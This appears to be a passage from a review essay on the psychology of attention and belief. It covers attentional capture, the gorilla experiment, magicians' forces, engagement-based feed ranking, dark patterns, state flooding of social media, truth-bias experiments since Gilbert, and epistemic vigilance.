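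The dispute soon resumed. In *The Attentional Capture Debate*, Theeuwes (2023) argues that people in the suppression experiments were doing a difficult search, so they narrowed their attention to a small area and ignored what lay outside it. In *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures*, Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck (2023) reply that people in many of these studies used shapes across the display to find the target, which they could not have done if their attention had been that narrow. In *Shattering the Attentional Window*, Lien and Ruthruff (2023) add that odd colours can fail to capture attention in an easy search, and that sudden onsets can capture it in a difficult one. The evidence seems to me to favour Theeuwes's critics on colour, but Lien and Ruthruff's result for sudden onsets is a reason not to assume that people can suppress everything conspicuous.

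A car dealer's flashing sign should work best on someone strolling past with no plan, and less well on someone looking for a particular car, especially once she has seen a few such signs. Capture in these experiments lasts a fraction of a second, so holding attention for longer, as the designers of online feeds try to do, takes other methods.

### The gorilla

Concentration protects people from distractions, but it also makes them miss things they would want to know about. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock called this inattentional blindness in 1992. In the best-known demonstration, published by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in 1999, people watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. A woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game for about five seconds. Across the main versions of the experiment, 54% of the 192 viewers noticed.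 Among viewers who had to count bounced and thrown passes separately, 45% noticed, compared with 64% of those who kept a single count.

What people were looking for also affected whether they noticed the gorilla. It was black, and 58% of those who counted the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27% of those who counted the white team's passes and so had to ignore black figures. This fits the evidence that goals affect what captures attention, and it shows how someone who sets another person's task can influence what that person misses without hiding anything.

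Expertise does not remove the effect. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for small growths in lung scans that included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical growth. Twenty missed it, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. A warning helps people notice only the surprise they expect. In a later video by Simons, viewers who already knew about the gorilla saw it, but they were no better than others at noticing that the curtain changed colour and a player left.

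"Blindness" may be too strong a word. Makaela Nartker and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who say they noticed nothing can still guess the location or colour of the unexpected object better than chance. Some information about the object had evidently reached them, but they did not use it when asked whether anything unusual had appeared. A customer who misses the rust on a car in this way is unlikely to mention it when she negotiates the price.

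### Misdirection and forced cards

Magicians rely on such failures. Gustav Kuhn and Benjamin Tatler studied a trick in which the magician makes a cigarette disappear by dropping it into his lap in plain view, while he uses his gaze and other hand to draw attention elsewhere. Hardly anyone noticed the drop the first time, though almost everyone did on a second viewing. Whether people noticed did not depend on where they were looking at the time. Misdirection therefore has to control attention, and directing people's gaze is only one way to do that.

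Kuhn and Michael Land studied a trick in which a magician throws a ball into the air twice, then pretends to throw it again while keeping it in his hand. When he looked up as if following the ball, 68% of viewers reported seeing it leave his hand, compared with 32% when he looked at the hand. His gaze gave viewers false evidence about where the ball was going, so the trick worked more by misinforming them than by capturing their attention.

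Magicians also "force" choices by leading a spectator to a particular card while she believes she is choosing freely. Jay Olson and colleagues tested one such force in 2015. A magician flicked through a deck so that one card stayed in view longer than the rest, and asked people to pick a card they saw. They picked that card 98% of the time, and only 9% of them noticed the influence.

Forces that leave every option equally visible are weaker. Alice Pailhès and Kuhn laid four cards face down in a row and asked people to push one forward. About 52% chose the third from the left, which is easy to reach, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Reminding people that they were making a decision weakened the force. In another of their experiments, the performer used words and gestures to hint at the three of diamonds, then asked people to think of any card. About 18% named it, compared with roughly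 2% expected by chance from a full deck. These experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the magician succeeded far more often when he controlled which card people could see properly than when he tried to suggest one.

Magicians can even control the result without influencing the choice. In a technique called equivoque, the performer puts two cards on the table and asks the spectator to point to one. If she points to the card he wants, he uses it, and if she points to the other, he discards it and uses the remaining card. Since she doesn't know beforehand what her choice will mean, she can easily believe that it decided the outcome.

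The people in these experiments had no reason to prefer one card to another. A buyer who wants a reliable car does have preferences, and a dealer can't overcome them just by keeping one model in view longer. He can do more by showing her only the cars he wants to sell, because she can't choose a better one she doesn't know about.

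## How attention is held, flooded and turned away

A flashing sign can attract a glance, but holding or diverting attention for longer depends more on what people find when they look. The company behind an online feed needs people to keep looking for an hour and come back the next day, so it can fill the feed with things that keep them there. A government that wants people to look away from something for weeks can bury the awkward story under cheerful ones. Some writers also claim that making an idea embarrassing to hold can keep people away from it.

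### Ranking by predicted engagement

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. A program estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or linger on each post. It then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In the code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5.

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a photograph of a friend's dog and almost no chance of replying to it. An insult to her political party has only a 2% chance of a like but a 5% chance of an angry reply. Counting likes and replies alone, the scores are:

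Photograph: 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10

Insult: 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.685

The insult goes to the top of her feed, although nobody at the company set out to make her angry.

It is hard to tell from popularity alone whether real rankings favour such posts, because people may choose to follow angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, separated the two explanations. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

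The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much values typically vary). The difference was 0.75 standard deviations among political tweets. The chosen tweets also contained more hostility to the other party and left readers feeling slightly worse about that party.

Overall, users wanted to see the tweets the algorithm chose very slightly more than the newest ones, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. This gap between what holds people's attention and what they say they want suggests that the ranking partly exploits a weakness. Stated wishes aren't a perfect guide either. When Milli and colleagues used them to re-rank the tweets, the anger fell, but most of the hostility that disappeared was aimed at the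 user's own side.

### Do feeds change political views?

Some critics hoped that returning to chronological feeds would reduce polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* by moving consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, their political knowledge, polarization and other main attitudes did not change significantly.

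The experiment behind this result may have compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. At the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed to push down untrustworthy election news. Chhandak Bagchi and other critics of the study told Courthouse News that these changes had cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%.

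Small effects could also add up. The experiment could detect a change in hostility between parties as small as about 0.03 standard deviations, and that hostility grew by about 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over forty years. Changing one person's feed for a few months also doesn't change her friends or what they post. But feeds are unlikely to be the main cause of this long rise. It began well before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it was steepest among the groups least likely to use the internet.

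*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) suggests another reason why switching an algorithm off does so little. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, these users were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it.

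The algorithm had led new users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would stay in their feeds even if they later switched the algorithm off. This would explain the null result at Meta, where users had already spent years with an algorithm. However, only 24% of the participants on X had begun with the chronological feed. They had to choose that feed, so they may have differed from the rest in ways the survey did not measure. The experiment also found no effect on party loyalty or on hostility between parties.

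Changing how many hostile political posts people see can change how they feel about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic norms. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer in people shown fewer of these posts and colder in those shown more.

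About three-quarters of the participants reported that the extension had not affected their experience of X, so most did not notice its influence. Piccardi and colleagues also found that people felt angrier or less angry while using the feed, but they detected no difference in emotions in a survey after the experiment. The researchers did not follow participants long enough to learn whether the two-point shift lasted.

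Together, these experiments show much clearer control over what people see, and often how long they stay, than over their political views.

### Habit and self-control

A popular explanation of why people keep checking their phones comes from animal experiments. In the 1950s, Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner found that pigeons pecked at a high, steady rate when food came after an unpredictable number of pecks. Refreshing a feed also brings a reward only some of the time, and critics often compare it to pulling the lever of a slot machine.

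The evidence for this in people is less direct. In a 2021 study, Björn Lindström and colleagues analysed more than a million social media posts and found that people posted again sooner when they had been receiving likes at a higher rate. Theories of reward learning predict this pattern, but it doesn't show that likes on a fixed schedule would hold people less well.

Autoplay starts the next episode by itself, so viewers have to do something only if they want to stop. In an experiment with 76 American Netflix users, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that turning autoplay off reduced the average session length and the total time people watched each day.

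Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song measured the effect of habit on phone use in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They installed an app on the phones of about 2,000 American adults to record their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube. For three weeks they paid some of these people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of those apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group. This suggests that use is partly habitual, because the effect should have ended with the payments if people decided afresh each day how much to scroll.

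Other participants received no payment for cutting down but could set daily time limits for themselves, which took effect the next day. Over twelve weeks, they used the apps for about 22 minutes less per day. People content with their own use would have no reason to set such limits. Using an economic model fitted to these results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, while the 22 minutes was measured directly. On either figure, lost self-control accounts for less than half of the time people spend on these apps, and a fairly simple tool recovers some of that lost time.

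### Deceptive design

A company can also exploit a person's limited patience when they make a decision. Interface designs known as dark patterns often make one answer easy and the other tiring. A website may hide the "decline" button behind a menu, or word a question so that "no" means yes.

In a 2021 study, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how well this works. They told a large sample of Americans that they had been enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, which would be free at first and then carry a monthly fee. Some people could just accept or decline. In the mild version, the choices were "accept and continue" or "other options", and anyone trying to decline had to click through further screens and give a reason. The aggressive version added more screens about the dangers of identity theft, with a timer that kept people on each one.

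| Version | Share who accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

These are large effects for a few screens of text. Raising the monthly fee from $2.99 to $8.99 barely changed how many people accepted. The aggressive version made people noticeably angrier, but the mild one did not, so a company could more than double its sign-ups with little risk of a backlash. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. A second experiment tested techniques separately and found that hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked especially well.

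Even so, 58% of those who faced the aggressive version refused. Many of those who gave in were probably tired of refusing or confused about what they had agreed to, rather than convinced they wanted the plan. The study ended before anyone had to pay, so it can't show how many would have cancelled when the first bill arrived.

### Flooding

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Someone who wants to keep a fact from the public can therefore leave it available and publish so much else that few people get to it.

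Competition for attention can affect decisions even when nobody plans it. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when other news crowded the disaster off television. They estimated that a disaster during the Olympic Games needed three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

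The best-documented deliberate campaign is Chinese. Observers had long believed that the government paid people to argue with its critics online, supposedly at fifty cents a post. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested this in 2017 with a leaked archive of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. Workers had used the emails, mostly from 2013 and 2014, to report to their superiors which posts they had written, and this gave the researchers 43,757 known examples.

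The people who wrote these posts almost never used them to argue with anyone. Nearly all of them worked for government offices, and King, Pan and Roberts found no sign that they were paid per post. About 80% of the posts were what the researchers called cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs or local development. The posts came in bursts, for instance after riots in Xinjiang in June 2013. This suggests that officials used them to change the subject when they feared people might protest.

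To find out whether the pattern held elsewhere, the team found accounts in other places that behaved similarly and asked their owners whether they had posted for the government. About 59% said yes, almost the same share as among authors identified by the leak. Scaling up from Zhanggong to the whole country, the team estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. This total is much less certain than the description of the posts because it assumes that one district is representative of the rest of China.

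The study measured what officials did, not how many readers they distracted. An experiment by Yuyu Chen and David Yang, published in 2019, suggests that it may take little effort to keep people away from news. The researchers gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites. But when the researchers also paid some students for a few months to answer quizzes based on foreign news, those students kept reading it after the payments stopped and became more critical of the government.

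### Ideas that people avoid because of who holds them

People also ignore an idea because of who else believes it. A customer who hears only cranks complain about a car's brakes may not look into the complaint, partly because cranks are often wrong and partly because she doesn't want to sound like one. If so, someone could keep a faulty car from being investigated by making sure that its most visible critics are ridiculous.

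A far more sweeping claim, published online in 2023 under the name "clown attacks", is that fear of losing status can stop people, without their noticing, from considering whole lines of thought, and that governments or intelligence agencies deliberately exploit this. The stated confidence was over 90% that the human brain is highly vulnerable to the technique, and over 70% that its use is common and deliberate. The main example was the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which many people dismissed in 2020 because of who was promoting it.

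Experiments support the milder part of this claim. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One on atomic submarines, for instance, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The net share of students who moved towards an article's position was 23% when the source was trustworthy and about 7% when it was untrustworthy. In 2013 Nadia Bashir and colleagues found that people were less inclined to act on an article about climate change when its author fitted the stereotype of an environmental activist. Stephen Nicholson reported in 2012 that American voters moved away from a policy when they learned that the other party's leader supported it.

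These studies measured whether people agreed with an idea, not whether they were able to consider it. Hovland and Weiss's students remembered the articles equally well whatever the source, and four weeks later the difference in opinion had disappeared. The discredited source had made students discount the argument for a while, but they had still taken it in. However, the students had to read what the researchers gave them. Outside a laboratory, people who dislike a source can skip the article, and none of these experiments measured how often they do.

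The claim of deliberate mass use has much weaker support. Its supporters argue that large platforms have enough data on human behaviour to discover such techniques by trial and error, and that users would not notice. But that ability isn't evidence that platforms have used it. Supporters also expect a covert campaign to leave no visible traces, which makes the claim very hard to test. Governments do attack people's reputations. Between 1956 and 1971, for example, the FBI's COINTELPRO programme spread damaging stories about civil rights leaders and other activists. But that programme targeted particular people, and it isn't evidence that anyone promotes foolish speakers to millions of users to bury an idea.

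One critic of the 2023 claim replied that people have always been able to have a low-status person voice an unwelcome idea, and that this is not an especially effective way to persuade anyone. He also rejected the comparison with software, because a flaw in an operating system can give an attacker total control, whereas a human weakness such as a taste for junk food might lead someone to eat 5% more. A defender of the claim answered that religions, parties and nations have persuaded people to act completely against their own interests without any new technology. This is a fair objection to the 5% figure, but such movements, like cults, depend on long contact with their members, which a ridiculous stranger in a feed does not have.

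Another critic thought there was about a 70% chance that someone had used the technique deliberately, and considered the laboratory theory a good candidate for such use, but saw no evidence that the technique was widespread. The theory's later history is also evidence against a lasting block. The origin of the virus is still disputed, but by 2023 the FBI had publicly favoured a laboratory accident, and polls found that most Americans thought one likely.

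## Whether people believe what they understand

Some psychologists think that understanding a claim includes accepting it, if only for a moment, and that rejecting it takes further effort. On this view, a customer who understands a dealer's claim that "this car has had one owner" already believes it, whereas most people would say that she still has to decide. If these psychologists are right, a manipulator can make someone believe a false claim just by keeping them too busy to reject it.

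### A library with two systems of labels

The disagreement goes back to the seventeenth century. René Descartes treated judgement as an act of will. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in his view, the intellect presents a complete thought and the will then separately accepts or rejects it. Baruch Spinoza thought that having an idea already means accepting it, and that only rejecting it takes a further act.

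Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, turned Descartes's and Spinoza's views into psychological models by imagining a library of mostly factual books. The librarians could put a red label on every novel and a blue one on everything else. A new book has no label, so anyone can see that it hasn't been read. On Descartes's model the mind works like this, and a claim in memory can have a "true" label, a "false" label or, as *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* points out, no label. The librarians could instead label only the novels. This saves a lot of work, but an unread novel then looks like a factual book. On Spinoza's model the mind works this way, and a claim counts as true until the person labels it false.

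Both models predict the same answers from someone who has time to finish assessing a claim, so Gilbert and colleagues looked at what happens when something interrupts her. If Descartes's model is right, she is left with a claim she has not yet judged true or false, and she should be no more likely to mistake false claims for true ones than the reverse. Spinoza's model predicts that an interruption can only prevent her from rejecting a claim, so she should still believe true claims but also believe false ones she would otherwise have rejected.

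### Invented words and smiling men

In the first experiment, 35 students read 28 statements such as "a twyrin is a doctor", which they took to be about the Hopi language. The supposed Hopi words were made up, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students marked each statement as true, false, never labeled, or not seen before.

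| What students remembered | Without interruption | With interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True statements as true | 55% | 58% |
| True statements as false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements as false | 55% | 35% |
| False statements as true | 21% | 33% |

The students don't seem to have answered "true" whenever they forgot a statement. Gilbert and colleagues included statements nobody had seen, and students who thought they recognised one called it false more often than true. But the evidence was thin, because each student saw only two interrupted false statements and the rise from 21% to 33% fell just short of statistical significance.

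A second experiment tested whether a warning helps. Twenty students watched videos of smiling men and learned, just before or just after each face, whether the man was really happy. A distracting task involving tones cut correct answers about insincere smiles from 65% to 35% but made little difference for sincere ones. Students who learned in advance that a smile was false did no better, but the analysis covered only 18 people, each of whom saw four faces interrupted by the task, so it could easily have missed a benefit.

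The third experiment involved no interruption. Thirty students memorised facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. They then speed-read some statements about glarks without judging them, and judged the same statements roughly ten seconds later. They correctly rejected 75.5% of the false statements they had speed-read and 83.1% of those they had not. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that reading the statements had left the students with some belief in them. But people tend to find a claim more convincing the second time they meet it, which could explain the result even if the students did not believe the statements when they first read them.

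### Sentencing a robber

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, tested whether interruption also affects decisions. Volunteers playing the part of a judge read reports of two robberies as the text crawled across a screen. True statements were in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and excused the other. Half the volunteers also had to press a button whenever the digit 5 appeared among numbers crawling below the text. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, gives the average prison terms they recommended:

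| Readers | False details made the crime look worse | False details excused the crime |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | 11.15 years | 5.83 years |
| Not busy | 7.03 years | 6.03 years |

The false details made a difference of more than five years among the busy readers and one year among the others, although everyone could tell from the colours which details were false. Busy readers also remembered more of the false statements as true. In another experiment, the team hurried people instead of giving them a second task, and false information about a student then affected how much they liked the student. These results matter more for manipulation than a mistake about a twyrin does, because people acted on what they had read.

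### Claims that people can check

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) suspected that people lose track of a statement's falsity mainly when knowing it is false is uninformative. Someone who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor has learned almost nothing about what it is, but learning that a neighbour does not own a television is more informative. The researchers repeated the interruption experiment with statements about people, and interruption harmed memory for falsity only when the statement's falsity was uninformative. In a second experiment, people recognised a word implied by a statement faster if they knew the statement was true than if they didn't know whether it was true or false. Spinoza's model predicts that a statement of unknown status would have the same effect as a true one.

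Readers also have no way to check a claim that contains nonsense words. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann (2009) compared statements that most people could judge at once, such as "soft soap is edible", with statements on subjects they knew little about. When people had the relevant knowledge, they rejected false statements even under cognitive load. In another experiment, sentences appeared one word at a time and people only had to say whether a certain word was spelt correctly. They were slower to say yes when that word made the sentence false, although the sentence's truth was irrelevant to the task. Some plausibility checking therefore seems to be automatic. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation*, a review of this research, argues that people spontaneously reject falsehoods as well as accept claims.

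In 2022 Marion Vorms and colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment, using a plan registered in advance, and varied how plausible the statements were. Interrupted people tended to remember implausible statements as false, not true. This is a serious problem for Spinoza's model, because if people accept a statement before doing any checking, its plausibility should not affect whether they initially accept it.

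Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder tested the labels more directly in 2013. People read trivia from one source that was always right, one that was always wrong and one that was right half the time. Those who knew this in advance were better at remembering which source a statement came from, with similar improvement for true and false statements, but not for the half-reliable source. If people labelled only false claims, knowing in advance should have helped them only with the source that was always wrong.

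Chris Street and Daniel Richardson argued in 2015 that the answers people are allowed to give create part of the bias. Someone who is undecided but must answer "true" or "false" has to guess, and "true" is a sensible guess because most of what people hear is true. When Street and Richardson let people say they were unsure, they found a much smaller early bias towards belief. Gilbert's students could report that the screen had given no verdict, but they had no way to say they were unsure about a verdict it had given.

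The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends a version of Spinoza's model on which people believe any claim as soon as they represent it in their minds. *Biased by our imaginings* gives the example "dogs are made of paper", which on this view readers would believe for an instant and then reject. A belief that brief would be of no use to a dealer, because it would end before the customer could sign anything. Defenders of the model can say that someone who takes a fraction of a second to reject the claim that soap is edible may have believed it for even less time, and that a mind might hold two contradictory beliefs at once. But this reply could fit almost any result. *Biased by our imaginings* also objects that calling a state a belief usually helps to explain what a person does, and that this advantage disappears if the word is used in such an unusual sense.

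### False details in a story

Distraction may also matter less than Gilbert and colleagues thought. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, repeated the crime-report experiment in French. In their first version, 74 students listened to a man and a woman take turns reading each report. The students knew that one of them read only false statements. Half the students also counted forms of the verb *avoir* as they listened. The false details influenced how severely the students judged the criminals, and counting verbs made no difference to this.

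A second version with 43 students, using coloured text and digits much as in the 1993 study, gave the same result. The digits may have been a poor distraction, since students responded correctly to only 18% of them and perhaps ignored the rest. But in both versions the distracted students remembered the statements less accurately overall, so the second task did take some of their attention.

In later experiments, Pantazi and colleagues still found the bias when a report contained as many false statements as true ones. The bias was much weaker when the statements came as a list instead of a story. This may explain part of the disagreement, because many of the studies that count against Spinoza used unconnected sentences. In the more recent experiments reported in *Processing of veracity cues*, which used connected accounts of events, people also remembered false details as true more often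 than true details as false. Changing how clear the labels were did not remove the bias.

Readers may have rejected the false details at once and later remembered them without the label marking them as false, so these errors do not show that readers believed the details at first. In the first experiment by Pantazi and colleagues, students who misjudged a statement they had never heard were more likely to call it false than true, so the false details from the reports may have seemed true partly because they were familiar. It makes little difference to a defendant, though, whether the judge believed a false detail from the start or forgot that it was false.

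### Repeated claims and corrected ones

Familiarity can make a claim more convincing even outside a story. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students on three occasions, two weeks apart, to rate how likely various statements were to be true. Ratings of the statements repeated each time rose from about 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new ones hardly changed. A common explanation is that people process a familiar claim more easily and take this ease as a sign of truth. Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies in 2010 and estimated the effect of repetition at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on the comparison.

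In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a false statement, such as that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots, led people to rate it as more true even when they knew the right answer. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber later repeated statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure raised ratings the most and each further one added less. People may still disbelieve a statement they rate as more true, because repetition may only move it from seeming certainly false to seeming probably false.

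Corrections do not always undo a claim completely. In an experiment published by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert in 1994, people read that a warehouse fire had started near a cupboard holding paint and gas cylinders, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint when asked to explain the smoke. They did so less if the story gave another cause, such as arson. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) reviews such findings and links them to myths about vaccines, which led some parents to refuse to immunise their children.

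False information usually has little influence after it is corrected. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky estimated the remaining influence in 2020 from 32 studies as a correlation of about 0.05. This influence may vary between people. Scientific American describes a study in which people who scored low on a test of cognitive ability kept judging a fictitious person by damaging information after the researchers told them it was false.

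*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports an experiment that also bears on Spinoza's model. People who read a correction of a false claim they had not seen before later believed the claim less than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. Reading the correction under cognitive load removed this benefit, but it did not make people believe the claim more than those who had never seen it. Spinoza's model predicts that it would, because understanding the claim would make people believe it and load would stop them from rejecting it.

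### Trust and the detection of lies

The deception researcher Timothy Levine explains trust with his truth-default theory, which does not depend on how the mind stores claims. It holds that people normally presume that others are honest, often without considering that they might not be. They begin to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive for lying, a contradiction with known facts or a warning from someone else. The presumption makes sense if, as Levine argues, most people lie rarely and a few people tell most of the lies.

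A tendency to believe what they understand would also help explain why people are poor at spotting lies. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether speakers were lying, usually without special training or other evidence. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly judged 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they leaned towards belief.

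These studies generally contained about as many lies as truths, which makes trust look more foolish than it usually is. If nine statements in ten were honest, people who judged as well as those in the studies would be right about 60% of the time:

0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47% = 59.6%

Someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time, though any liar could fool her.

Suppose a dishonest car dealer chats about football while his customer reads the car's papers. On Spinoza's model, she will believe whatever she understood but had no attention left to reject, even if it was implausible. On Descartes's model, she will not yet have judged some of the claims, and the dealer gains only if he can get her to guess whether they are true before she returns to them. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies Spinoza's prediction to people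 looking up medical advice under stress or time pressure.

A car dealer might chat to a buyer to distract her while he makes claims about a car. The work of Richter and Vorms suggests that the chat could help him convince her that the car has had "one owner", which she can't check against what she knows, but not that "this car runs without fuel". On Levine's theory, she would probably have believed "one owner" without the distraction. The distraction would help the dealer mainly if it kept her from noticing a reason for suspicion, such as a second owner's name in the papers.

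## How people check what they are told

Finding a second owner's name in a car's papers helps a customer only if she compares it with what the dealer told her. Epistemic vigilance is the capacity for such checking. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people could not have kept talking to one another without it.

### Why anyone listens

Listeners want true information they can use, but speakers want to affect their listeners, and a falsehood sometimes does this better than the truth. If listening had harmed people on average, evolution would have favoured those who ignored what others said, and speakers would have had no reason to speak. Since humans talk constantly, Sperber and colleagues conclude that listeners can adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

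Some animals don't need to check signals because the signals are hard to fake. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors, describes one such signal in the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs are near. A sick or injured gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can take the jump as evidence that the animal would outrun them. Words are easier to fake, because anyone can say "this car has had one owner". Mercier adds that chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something. He thinks our ancestors started out similarly suspicious, and that being able to check messages let them accept more of what they were told.

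The philosopher Kourken Michaelian replies in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013) that communication would also survive if most speakers were honest, even if listeners were poor at detecting lies. The 54% average for lie detection suggests that they are. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Of 46 studies that tested this, five found that liars avert their gaze more than honest people, six found the opposite, and 35 found no relationship.

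Michaelian thinks people tend to be honest because lying is difficult and unpleasant. Liars have to invent a story, keep it consistent and suppress the truth, and they usually feel bad and risk their reputations. Listeners can therefore trust by default, much as in Levine's truth-default theory. Levine thinks a few liars are so obvious that almost anyone would catch them, while the rest give nothing away. This would explain why training and police experience hardly improve how well people detect lies.

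Sperber (2013), in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, replies that listeners' vigilance is largely what makes speakers honest. He has a point, because a liar needs a consistent story only if somebody might notice inconsistencies, and he loses his reputation only if somebody finds him out. Michaelian accepts that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or from others, but he reserves the word "vigilance" for catching a lie as the speaker tells it. Much of the dispute is about what counts as vigilance. A customer who discovers a month later that her car had a second owner can damage the dealer's reputation, but she has already bought the car. To avoid buying it, she has to check the claim and the dealer's reasons for making it, since she can learn little from his face.

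### Checking the claim

Checking every claim against everything one knows would take far too long. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people avoid most of this work because understanding a sentence already brings the relevant knowledge to mind. Suppose a listener believes that Gil is a doctor, and a friend tells her that Gil is 22. Medical training takes years, so either the friend is wrong or Gil is not a doctor, and the listener will give up whichever belief she holds less firmly. The automatic plausibility checks that Richter found fit this account. But these checks depend on what the listener already believes, so a false claim that matches her expectations will pass.

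People also give little weight to other people's opinions. In experiments on advice, a person makes an estimate, hears someone else's and may then revise her own. If she values a car at $6,000, hears $9,000 and settles on $7,000, she has moved a third of the way, so the advice has a weight of one-third. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported in 2000 that people estimating the dates of historical events gave advice a weight of roughly 30%. If neither person knows more than the other, moving halfway usually gives a better answer because the two errors partly cancel. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in 2009 that the average weight combines many people who ignore the advice completely with others who take the midpoint.

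Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported in 2007 that people gave advice too little weight on easy tasks but too much on hard ones. A customer who knows nothing about engines may therefore resist advice about them less than average results from advice studies suggest.

A good argument can move people much further than a bare opinion. In a well-known logic puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose E alone or E and 4, but the answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups that could discuss it. Since few groups would have started with a majority who knew the answer, many students must have recognised a good argument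 when they heard one. In Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, Mercier says that even children of two and a half can tell very strong arguments from very weak ones.

People don't always make the effort to check what they are told. In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman gave students arguments for a compulsory final examination. Students who thought the exam might start the next year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. Those who thought it would start in ten years responded mainly to whether the arguments supposedly came from an expert or a school pupil. A buyer has more at stake than the students in the ten-year group, but may still judge a minor clause in a contract by who explains it.

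### Checking the speaker

A speaker deserves trust on a subject if he knows about it and means to tell the truth. Children start to take both into account early. At 16 months they notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by two they often contradict statements they think are false.

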